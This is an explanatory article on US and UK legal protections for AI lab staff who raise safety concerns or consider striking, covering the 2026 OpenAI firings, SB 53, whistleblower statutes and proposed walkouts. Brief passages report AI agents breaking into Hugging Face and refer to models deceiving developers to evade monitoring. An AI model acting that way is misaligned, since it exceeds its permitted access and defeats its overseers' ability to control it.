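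OpenAI replied that it agreed with these recommendations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that an internal memo said the company "strongly" agreed, and that Wang answered, "Let's see how that pans out." Korbak later said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties. Their fear is plausible whichever account is true, because staff who do not know what the three did wrong cannot know how to avoid doing the same.

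### The reaction in Congress

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said on the day of the first report that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman, asking for answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Individual members have no subpoena power, so only a committee could force the company to answer.

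The letter also mentions two OpenAI employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

None of the three is known to have filed a charge or a lawsuit, and no court or agency is known to have made a finding. The three have until about the start of April 2027 to file a charge with the NLRB. California generally allows whistleblowers three years to sue over retaliation.

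### How a claim under the NLRA would run

Some of what the three did was clearly concerted. Balesni wrote his proposal with colleagues. In July, Wang and more than a thousand other employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. Korbak's conversations with METR are harder to classify because he was carrying out an assignment, which is not by itself group action. The October letter was a joint protest about the dismissals, but it came a week after they happened, so it could not have caused them. The letter would matter if OpenAI punished the three again, for example over their equity, because the Board generally treats former employees as employees for this purpose.

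The researchers' case is weakest on the subject of their activity, because readable reasoning, access for auditors and the pace of development all concern what OpenAI builds and how it checks it. The researchers could argue that they need a model's written reasoning to do their work, much as Jan Leike's team needed computing power, and that a design that hides it makes their job impossible. OpenAI would answer that product design is its own business, and existing Board decisions mostly favour that answer.

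The three would do better with a complaint about the rules for talking to evaluators. A vague rule that can get people fired is a working condition, and Korbak now wants companies to say clearly how staff may deal with auditors. It isn't publicly known whether any of the three raised this with colleagues or managers before they were dismissed. Anthropic has since told its staff what they may share with METR, with exceptions that include the internal design of its models. A similar list at OpenAI might have prevented much of this dispute.

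If OpenAI claimed that any of the three was a supervisor, it would have to prove it. Nothing public shows that anyone reported to any of them. Wang's status is the least clear, because a program manager coordinates other people's work and she had been involved in recruiting. If executives routinely hired the people she recommended, she might count as a supervisor. Balesni's proposal should not make him a managerial employee, because executives were free to ignore it.

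If the researchers overcame these obstacles, the dispute would depend on OpenAI's motive under the *Wright Line* test. OpenAI knew about their advocacy, most of which took place in front of its executives. The three could point to the different reasons they were given, the lack of anything in writing, and the spokeswoman's remark about the email access. OpenAI could respond that its inquiry began with a newspaper leak, not a protest, that it had assigned Korbak to METR, and that it had publicly agreed with much of what they wanted.

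The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees, and almost none of it is public. The security team questioned others too, but nobody outside the company knows what it found on their phones or whether it disciplined them. Korbak calls disappearing messages "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If many OpenAI staff used them with outside researchers and kept their jobs, the company's explanation would look weak. OpenAI might cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it fired in 2024 over an alleged leak. According to the Free Press Journal, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. His case suggests that OpenAI has been strict about such sharing before. But he also said he had criticised the company's security to its board, so the three dismissed employees could cite his case too.

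OpenAI might also have made an honest mistake. Balesni said part of him wished the dismissals were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). Under *Burnup & Sims*, such a mistake would violate the NLRA only if the conversations with METR and Greenblatt were protected, and on the public facts they probably were not.

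The search of the phones raises the separate issue of how far an employer's investigation may go. An employer may investigate a leak of its designs, but it would risk committing an unfair labour practice if its investigators asked who had signed a petition about pay or who was planning a walkout. Since 2004, employees without a union have had no right to bring a colleague to an investigative interview. California restricts employers from demanding to see staff's personal messages, but makes an exception for messages that the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct, so a company may still ask to see messages on employees' own phones.

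### SB 53: who may warn whom

Whistleblower laws are a better fit for warnings about AI because they do not require a connection with working conditions. The most relevant is SB 53, a California statute in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models using computing power above a very high threshold.

The whistleblower terms in California's AI safety law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws*. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. An engineer who tests models for dangerous behaviour should qualify, but a colleague who makes them faster may not, even if she notices the danger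 first. Korbak and Balesni probably qualified because they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang's status would depend on her day-to-day work.

A covered employee can make a protected report on either of two grounds. The first is a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of the ways the section lists, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

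The second ground is a breach of SB 53's transparency rules, which require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company skips a test it committed to in its framework, a covered employee can report that without showing that anyone is in danger. This is probably the more useful ground for most safety staff, because a missed test is much easier to prove than the danger of a future catastrophe.

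The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, lists four kinds of recipient: the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. METR, Redwood Research and newspapers are not among them. If OpenAI fired Korbak for the way he talked to METR, SB 53 would not help him. It might help the three if they could prove that OpenAI really fired them for what they had told executives. Even then, a warning that future designs may be harder to monitor is probably too general to count as a specific danger. The two unnamed employees' warning about unmonitored tests comes closer to describing one.

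A frontier developer may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making these reports. A confidentiality agreement could not be enforced to stop an employee from contacting the Attorney General, but it would still bind her when she talked to anybody else. The company must tell staff about their rights, for instance by posting notices at work and informing new hires (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025).

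Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must update the whistleblower monthly on its investigation and share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any the report accuses. The law protects an internal report as fully as a letter to the Attorney General, and an internal report also creates a dated record that the company knew of the concern.

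### Labor Code section 1102.5

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in any industry or job who report information to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of a federal, state or local law or rule.

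The text in LegalFina's *Section § 1101* protects a report "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so OpenAI could not defeat a claim from someone in Korbak's position just by saying that raising problems was part of the job. It also forbids retaliation against someone because the employer believes she "may disclose" information to one of the listed recipients. A company that fired a researcher to stop her from going to the Attorney General would therefore break the law even if she had not yet decided to go.

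The section does not cover a danger unless it also involves a breach of law, which is a large gap. Releasing a risky model is mostly legal, but the Hugging Face break-in may have violated computer crime laws, so an employee who told her manager about it early on would have had a good claim to protection. The section also does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. OpenAI would rely on that exception if it could show that the three had passed on details of its model designs, which they deny.

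Both California laws have rules of proof that favor the employee more than *Wright Line* does. She must show that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. General statements about a breach of trust would be unlikely to meet that standard, so OpenAI would have to produce the details it has so far kept private.

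### Immunity for trade secrets

Employees who have evidence of wrongdoing often fear a lawsuit more than dismissal, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives them some protection. Under the Act, nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that does not cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act.

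The immunity is narrow. It stops a company from suing an employee for theft of its secrets, but not from firing her. It does not cover reports about dangers that break no law, and it does not excuse opening files without authorisation. It applies only to trade secret claims, so an employee sued for breach of contract would need another defence, such as SB 53. Its most useful feature may be that it covers disclosures to lawyers, so a researcher who is unsure whether what she has seen is illegal can show it to her own lawyer before deciding whether to tell anyone else.

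### New York, Illinois and the Senate bill

The other laws that might protect AI staff differ mainly in whether danger alone is enough.

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the state's AI transparency rules | Attorney General, federal authority, manager, covered colleague who can investigate |
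| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee | Suspected breach of law | Government agency, manager, colleague who can investigate |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor or public body |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Government agencies, supervisors, officers and directors |
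| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (Senate bill) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Breach of federal law involving AI, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security flaws that expose advanced AI to theft | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |

New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, appears to have no whistleblower terms of its own, so staff there depend on section 740. The gap matters less because section 740 covers every employee and requires a substantial and specific danger, without a threshold of 50 casualties. A tester in New York who told her manager that a model gave dangerous medical advice could be protected, while a tester in San Francisco might have to find a law that the advice broke. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, and its general Whistleblower Act has covered dangers since January 2025. The Act also seems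 to cover reports to supervisors at organisations under contract to the employer. This might protect some reports to an outside evaluator, though the wording has hardly been tested.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would give employees the same protection in every state. An employee would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back and twice her lost pay. No contract could waive these rights or send the dispute to arbitration first, which would remove the kind of obstacle that the SpaceX engineers spent years fighting over their harassment claims.

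The bill would not have protected conversations with METR either, because it covers only disclosures to officials, members of Congress and people inside the company. Twenty-two groups have endorsed it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. But the Senate referred it to a committee in May 2025 and had taken no further action by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

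### The draft federal bill

Congress could also weaken the state laws. A draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating became public in the autumn of 2026. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and strongly opposes the draft, says it would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations, or report incidents. He thinks it would undo most of the flagship AI laws in California, Illinois and New York.

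He does not list whistleblower protection among the powers that states would lose. If he has described the draft fully, SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive, but it would protect fewer reports. The ban covers employees who report either a catastrophic danger or a breach of California's transparency rules. If federal law cancelled those rules, an employee would have to rely on catastrophic danger, which is much harder to show. Section 1102.5 would be safer because it is a general employment law and also covers breaches of federal law. It would protect an employee who reported a violation of whatever duties Congress put in place of California's.

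The draft has no legal force, and Anthropic has said it will rewrite the language on state law. Staff who want to keep the present protections could ask for a sentence that expressly preserves state whistleblower laws. Many federal statutes contain such a sentence.

### Why a report is protected and a stoppage is not

All of these laws protect giving information to someone who can act on it. A walkout may reveal nothing that managers do not already know, but it pressures them to change their minds, and in the United States the NLRA governs that kind of pressure. States could not easily add walkouts to their whistleblower laws, because *Garmon* generally leaves such disputes to the NLRB. Congress could, but the Senate bill covers only lawful acts of providing information or helping with an investigation.

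Suppose a tester tells the Attorney General on Monday that her company skipped a safety test its framework requires, and on Tuesday joins nineteen coworkers in an afternoon walkout to demand that the company delay the release. SB 53 protects the report. If the company fires her on Wednesday, it will say the walkout was the reason, and the NLRA probably does not cover the walkout. She can answer that the report contributed to the decision, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her for the walkout alone. It could probably provide that evidence if it did not know about her report and fired everyone who walked out. It would have great difficulty doing so if it kept the other nineteen.

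Some of the laws protect a refusal to work, within tight limits. Under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an employer may not punish someone for refusing to take part in an activity that would break the law, and New York and Illinois have similar rules. The California law protects an employee only for refusing the unlawful task, not for stopping the rest of her work, which is almost the reverse of the *Elk Lumber* rule on partial strikes.

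SB 53 may have made this rule more useful to AI staff. The largest developers now have a legal duty to comply with their own published frameworks, so an engineer who refused an order to launch a model without a test that the framework requires could argue that she was refusing to break the law. No court appears to have considered this argument. The company might reply that its framework allowed the exception, or that the duty falls on the company and not on her. Her case would be stronger if she could name the passage in the framework and had already reported the problem in writing. If she refused because she thought the framework itself was too weak, section 1102.5 would not protect her or colleagues who stopped work to support her for that reason.

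## The 2026 proposals for AI staff to strike over safety

AI staff who think their company's safety rules are too weak get little help from whistleblower laws. In 2026 many of them tried to act together instead, signing two large open letters and setting up a coalition after a researcher's very public resignation. By November they were reading proposals for strikes.

### Two letters and a resignation

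In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight, and it was asking Google and OpenAI to allow the same uses. The signatories feared that each company would give in because it expected the others to, so they asked their leaders to refuse together. Nearly 1,000 people signed, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*.

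The companies did not act together. AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare* reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contract with Anthropic and later agreed to one with OpenAI that allows autonomous "kill chains", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Google let the Pentagon use its models for classified work, although more than 600 employees objected, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

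The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The launch-day list, as copied by akrolsmir in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison gives a later total of 1,324. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories asked Washington to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

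The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. A policy expert told Nolan (2026) that many of those he had spoken to did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) quotes both companies' statements of support. Signing therefore carried little risk, and the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many people would stop work against their managers' wishes.

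On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Indulgexpress, *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*). According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

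Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners later if the race went on. A whistleblower law would have helped him little, since he had no breach to report and his complaint was about the whole industry. In his thread he urged researchers at the labs to use the moment to demand different conditions, according to a Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

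Staff at several AI labs urged executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed, according to a *New York Times* story carried by the Irish Times and based on interviews with a dozen employees. Two days after Coxon's post, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to win "stronger safeguards" and help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin asked people thinking of leaving to also consider "how to use your leverage in staying".

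### No known walkout by December

As of early December 2026, there is no known case of employees at a frontier AI company walking out together over safety. The September dispute involving security guards at AI companies' offices was with the contractors who employ them and was not about AI safety. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) relays an Axios report of 24 November, based on more than two dozen interviews, that staff at both companies feared their unreleased models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely. Some wanted all new training to stop.

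The closest thing to a stoppage was one person's protest in London. In April 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, used sick leave and vacation to stop working the day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she called this a personal sick-out. She objected to military use, and thought talk of rogue AI let executives avoid responsibility for decisions they were making now.

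DeepMind staff have also considered "research strikes", in which they would abstain from work likely to improve core products such as the Gemini assistant, Computer Weekly reported in May. This tactic would be risky for American staff. If they kept doing their other work on full pay, the Board would probably treat it as a partial strike, and the company could fire them even if their demand were a pay rise.

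Google DeepMind's London staff are trying to form a union first. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that two unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles recognition disputes, for a ballot covering about 1,000 people. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that the staff want a contract that lets them refuse projects on ethical grounds. Managers reply that staff may negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. They are partly right, because British law obliges an employer to bargain with a union recognised in this way only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to more. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes", but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

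### Scott Alexander's proposal

In November Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, made the most detailed public case for AI staff to use American labour law. After talking to organisers, he argued that employees can form an informal group without seeking recognition as a union. He wrote that two employees with a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough, and that they could call the group a research council if "union" sounded too hostile.

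He is right that two employees can act in concert without a union, but he leaves out several limits. The Act would protect members for belonging to the group and planning demands only if the group were concerned with their interests as employees, so a reading group on human extinction would not qualify. Team leads who count as supervisors could be fired for joining, and the company would not have to bargain with the group.

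Alexander also thinks an informal group would avoid the restrictions that official unions face on non-workplace causes. That is only partly true, because the ban on secondary boycotts could also apply to a council that presented grievances to management.

He also claims that many safety issues are workplace issues, and gives whistleblower protection, auditing requirements and safety-team staffing as examples. He adds that if AI systems start building their successors, they will also take over researchers' jobs, so even colleagues who do not worry about extinction might join a protest about it. The claim fits staffing and the treatment of people who raise concerns well. It is harder to apply to auditing, because rules on what staff may tell an outside auditor affect whether they can be disciplined, but a demand that auditors approve each model is about the product.

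Alexander concedes that staff cannot turn every danger into a labour issue by arguing that the end of the world would damage their working conditions. His rule is that a general disaster counts only if it harms working conditions more than it harms everything else. The leading decisions do not seem to use that rule. Their test is whether the issue is directly connected with people's interests as employees. His rule also fits *Eastex* badly, since the minimum wage, which was at issue there, affects the whole economy. He probably still reaches the right result, because extinction would affect researchers in the same way as everyone else.

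He also argues that scarce researchers hardly need legal protection. Good ones are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable, he writes, so a company would not fire dozens of them even for an unprotected strike. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), relaying another Axios report, reports that bidding for talent pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions last year. It also describes researchers publicly criticising their employers' decisions and pushing executives towards stronger safety measures.

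Alexander is broadly correct that employees who strike over something outside the workplace lose only their protection from being fired. The strike itself is usually legal, and a court would probably refuse to order people back to work. In a 1982 case about the longshoremen's boycott of Soviet cargo, the Supreme Court held that the law against labour injunctions applied even though the stoppage was political.

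But scarcity protects some people much better than others. A company racing its competitors may think a researcher who trains its models is irreplaceable, but not one who finds reasons to delay them. OpenAI fired three safety staff in October 2026, and Google fired dozens of people after the 2024 sit-ins. An employer can also let forty people walk out and then fire only the three who organised it, who would badly need the Act's protection.

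A company may replace strikers, but it may not then fire them on the grounds that their jobs are filled, and they can return when openings come up. Alexander is wrong that companies may fire replaced strikers, but he is right that top researchers would be hard to replace, especially during a one-day walkout.

### What the OpenAI revolt of 2023 proves

The best evidence for Alexander's view of bargaining power is the staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, the nonprofit board that controlled the company removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday more than 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors stepped down and brought him back, and the number of signers soon passed 700 of about 770 employees. On the night of the 21st the company announced that Altman would return, with a mostly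 new board.

OpenAI staff were threatening to leave for good, which made their threat more powerful than a walkout. Microsoft had offered Altman a job and, according to the letter, had assured OpenAI staff that it had jobs for all of them. The board could have been left with no employees. Participants in a one-day walkout promise to return the next morning, so the employer loses a day's work and some of its reputation.

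The threat also suited the signatories' own interests, because the crisis had put a planned sale of employee shares in doubt. Senior managers supported them, including Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. Even Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman, signed. Staff who strike for a slower release would probably be opposing their managers and asking colleagues to accept less valuable stock.

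The 2023 revolt at OpenAI shows that researchers can force a board to reverse itself within days if nearly all of them agree and another employer will hire them. It gives little evidence of whether a minority could win a costly safety measure. Forty people would have been 5% of the company's staff then and are about 1% now.

Someone who resigns, unlike a striker, also ordinarily has no legal right to return. A group that threatens to quit should be ready to do it, because the company can accept the resignations.

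### Forty researchers walk out for a day

In a hypothetical case, forty researchers at a Californian AI company email their demands to management on Wednesday, stay away without pay on Thursday and return on Friday. They have no union, and none of them is a supervisor or manager. They hand over any work that would be dangerous to leave, disclose no secrets and do not plan to walk out again. Whether the law protects them then depends on what they demand.

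| Demand | Grade | Main reason | What could change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more people on the safety team and an end to its weekend work | Likely protected | Staffing and hours are working conditions | A letter that mentions only danger to the public would weaken the claim |
| No punishment for staff who raise safety concerns internally | Likely protected | Discipline is a working condition | Asking for freedom to publish trade secrets would weaken it |
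| A cap on how much of their own research work AI may take over | Arguable | It protects their jobs but also decides how the company builds models | Asking for no layoffs, or for retraining, would make it likely protected |
| A three-month delay to the next model | Likely unprotected | When to release a product is a business decision | Asking for time to finish their tests without overtime would make it arguable |
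| An international treaty limiting AI | Likely unprotected | It has little connection with their jobs, and the company cannot grant it | Campaigning in their own time avoids the problem of stopping work |

The staffing demand resembles the *Misericordia* nurses' report, and researchers from other teams could join in support. The demand about raising concerns would be easier to defend if the company had recently fired someone for raising them. Both would still be workplace demands even if the researchers also hoped to make the model safer.

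The cap on automation is the most interesting demand because many of the year's fears concern AI systems that build their successors. Workers have long been able to strike over machines that threaten their jobs. Hollywood's screenwriters included limits on AI among the demands of their 148-day strike in 2023. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain with its union before contracting out its maintenance workers' jobs. A researcher whose work is about to be given to a model can make a similar complaint.

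The company would answer that automated research is what it is trying to invent, so capping it is a product decision. It might also quote the strikers' posts about extinction to argue that they were not worried about their jobs. Their motives should not matter if the Board judges the strike's purpose objectively, but in *Waters of Orchard Park* the majority relied on the women's testimony that they had been thinking of the residents. The researchers would do better to ask for guarantees about specific jobs than for a general limit on self-improving AI.

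A demand to delay the release is weaker because a delay need not change anyone's job. The researchers could say that testers must work weekends to meet the deadline, but the company could then resolve that complaint by offering overtime pay or more testers, without delaying the release. If the researchers would refuse that offer, weekend work is not their real objection.

The treaty demand also fails because an employer could publicly support a treaty but can't sign one, so a strike would put pressure on a company that cannot settle the dispute. Workers could still campaign for a treaty outside working hours. The NLRA might not protect even that, but California's law on employees' political activity probably would.

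If the forty put all five demands in one letter, the company could argue in its defence that the walkout was really about the release and the treaty, and that the other demands were there for legal cover. The *Misericordia* nurses kept their protection even though they included material about patients, but they had written a report, not stopped work. Organisers who want the Act's protection would be safer leaving the delay and the treaty out of the strike letter. Some will think those demands are the whole point of striking, and may prefer to risk including them.

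Protection also depends on who takes part. If five of the forty were team leads who set colleagues' bonuses, the company could probably fire those five and keep the other thirty-five, even if the only demand were for more staff.

### Coordinating across companies

Alexander hopes that groups at different companies will make deals with each other. In his example, OpenAI tells its researchers to switch to a "looped" transformer, a model design that shows less of its reasoning in writing. Altman says that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI does not. OpenAI's organisers then call friends at Anthropic, who promise to strike if their own company builds one, so neither company has to fear that the other will build one first.

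The secondary-boycott rules would not necessarily prohibit these strikes. Anthropic staff who struck over Anthropic's model design would have a dispute with their own employer, as would OpenAI staff who struck over OpenAI's. Two groups may also walk out on the same day, each for its own demands.

The danger comes from the business ties between AI companies. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic with computing power. If an organised group of Google engineers struck until Google cut off that supply, it would be using one company to put pressure on another, which the rules forbid. The Board also handles these charges much faster than a fired employee's. Under section 10(l) of the Act, it must give them priority and ask a court for an injunction if it finds reasonable cause. The companies could also sue the organisation for damages.

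Antitrust law is a further risk. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, which can include agreements between competitors to hold back a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. AI companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down, according to two people cited in the story The Irish Times drew on.

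Alexander answers that deals between unions attract less scrutiny. Unions do have an antitrust exemption, because otherwise almost any strike could count as a restraint of trade. In *Hutcheson* (1941) the Supreme Court said the exemption applies as long as a union acts in its own interest and does not combine with "non-labor groups". In *Allen Bradley* (1945) a New York electricians' union lost the exemption because it had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere.

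These cases are a problem for the proposal. Alexander recommends union deals partly because they could slow research when executives are not free to do so themselves. But the more the executives welcome or encourage such a deal, the more it looks like an agreement between companies made through their staff. An agreement about model design also has a weaker claim to the exemption than one about pay or jobs. Alexander admits that his example may be on the border of legality, and that the outcome might depend on whether it looked like a "nod-and-wink deal" between the chief executives.

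He would still be excited to see borderline cases because he expects weak sanctions and thinks litigation might continue past the point when he expects human-level AI. This is bad advice for anyone who would face the legal consequences. A court can issue an injunction within weeks, and a company that wins an antitrust suit can collect three times its losses. Serious violations can also be crimes, although prosecutors would be unlikely to start by charging a dozen researchers.

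Alexander does not mention a more immediate risk, the disclosure of trade secrets. To ask for help, OpenAI's organisers would have to tell people at a competitor about an unreleased model design. That could reveal a trade secret, which the NLRA does not protect, and OpenAI has already fired people whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information in dealings with outsiders. Groups at two companies can safely compare workloads, contract terms and public commitments. They can also lobby together, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did, because antitrust law generally does not apply to joint petitions to the government.

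### Staff on work visas

Many AI researchers in the United States hold temporary work visas. The NLRA covers them like other workers. Under immigration rules, a worker on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, does not lose her status solely because she joins a strike. The O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, has a similar rule.

The main risk for visa holders is losing their job. An H-1B holder who is fired generally has up to 60 days, or until her authorised stay ends if that is sooner, to find an employer who will sponsor her, change to another status or leave the country. A well-known researcher could probably find a sponsor in a week, but a junior evaluator whose reference mentions a walkout might not. Recent graduates working on student visas may be unemployed for only a limited total number of days, and dismissal can also disrupt an employer-sponsored application for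 permanent residence.

The Supreme Court held in *Sure-Tan* (1984) that workers cannot collect back pay for periods when they were not lawfully entitled to be present and employed in the United States. A researcher who had to leave the country after two months could therefore win at the Board three years later and be owed very little for the time since she left.

Organisers can reduce the pressure on visa holders by not publishing participants' names and not treating absence from the strike as disloyalty. Colleagues with citizenship or permanent residence can sign the letter and speak to managers instead. But a visa holder who joins the strike has stopped work even if her name appears nowhere, and her manager will probably notice. She should speak to an immigration lawyer beforehand.

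### Objections

Some people sympathetic to the cause think safety staff would lose the trust that makes them useful if they walked out. Much of their influence depends on access to unreleased models and to executives who will listen, and the companies can withdraw both. International Business Times notes that researchers can also get unusual freedom to discuss their work in public. After a strike, a company might trust fewer people with release decisions, or prefer to hire researchers who seem unlikely to protest.

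Alexander answers that employees who trust their leaders also have good reason to organise. Executives find it hard to make credible promises about safety when nobody inside can enforce them, and a group that would protest against a broken promise could solve that problem. This is a good argument for having a group, but a weaker one for striking at the first disagreement. The case for striking also depends on how much trust is left, because staff who believe their leaders ignore internal warnings have little to lose by damaging the relationship.

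Another worry is that a strike that held back only the most cautious company could let a less careful one, perhaps in China, take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab might prefer that everyone slow down, but all of them race because each does better by racing whatever the others do. This worry is a serious objection to a long strike for a unilateral pause, but it has little force against a one-day stoppage or a demand for ten more safety staff.

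Alexander's cross-company deals are meant to deter labs from racing ahead, since a lab that did so would face a strike by its own staff. He accepts that this has limited value because Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model in question. At the meeting after Coxon's resignation, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Employees could test that offer without stopping work by asking him to specify the rivals and the terms.

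The remaining objection is that people who think the work is too dangerous should leave. Quitting ends their part in it and removes the suspicion that they are protecting their stock. It can also be very effective. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. That Saturday Amodei published an essay saying that AI companies must slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Amodei had supported tools for pacing since July, so Coxon was not solely responsible, but an afternoon protest by forty people would probably have had less effect.

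Resignations lose force with repetition, however, and each one removes a worried person from the company. If only those who object leave, the remaining staff are less likely to object to anything. A walkout lets staff protest without losing their access. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin supports both loud objection from inside and public resignation. He thinks companies respond partly because they fear they will struggle to keep and hire talent, and either kind of protest can increase that fear.

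A dispute at DeepMind in the autumn suggests that the two can work together. In September, Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher, formally objected to a contract term that banned staff for life from criticising Google, and he says nothing changed. He and Liguori both resigned, and on 21 October they described the term publicly. Dozens of current employees then joined an internal discussion of it. According to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the term against people who leave, and by 3 November Google had removed the lifetime ban from new contracts.

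Google did not change existing contracts straight away, and staff kept pressing it to. Liguori came to think that resigning had not been the best way to use her leverage, or at least not the only way. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said in an interview that HR NEWS quotes.
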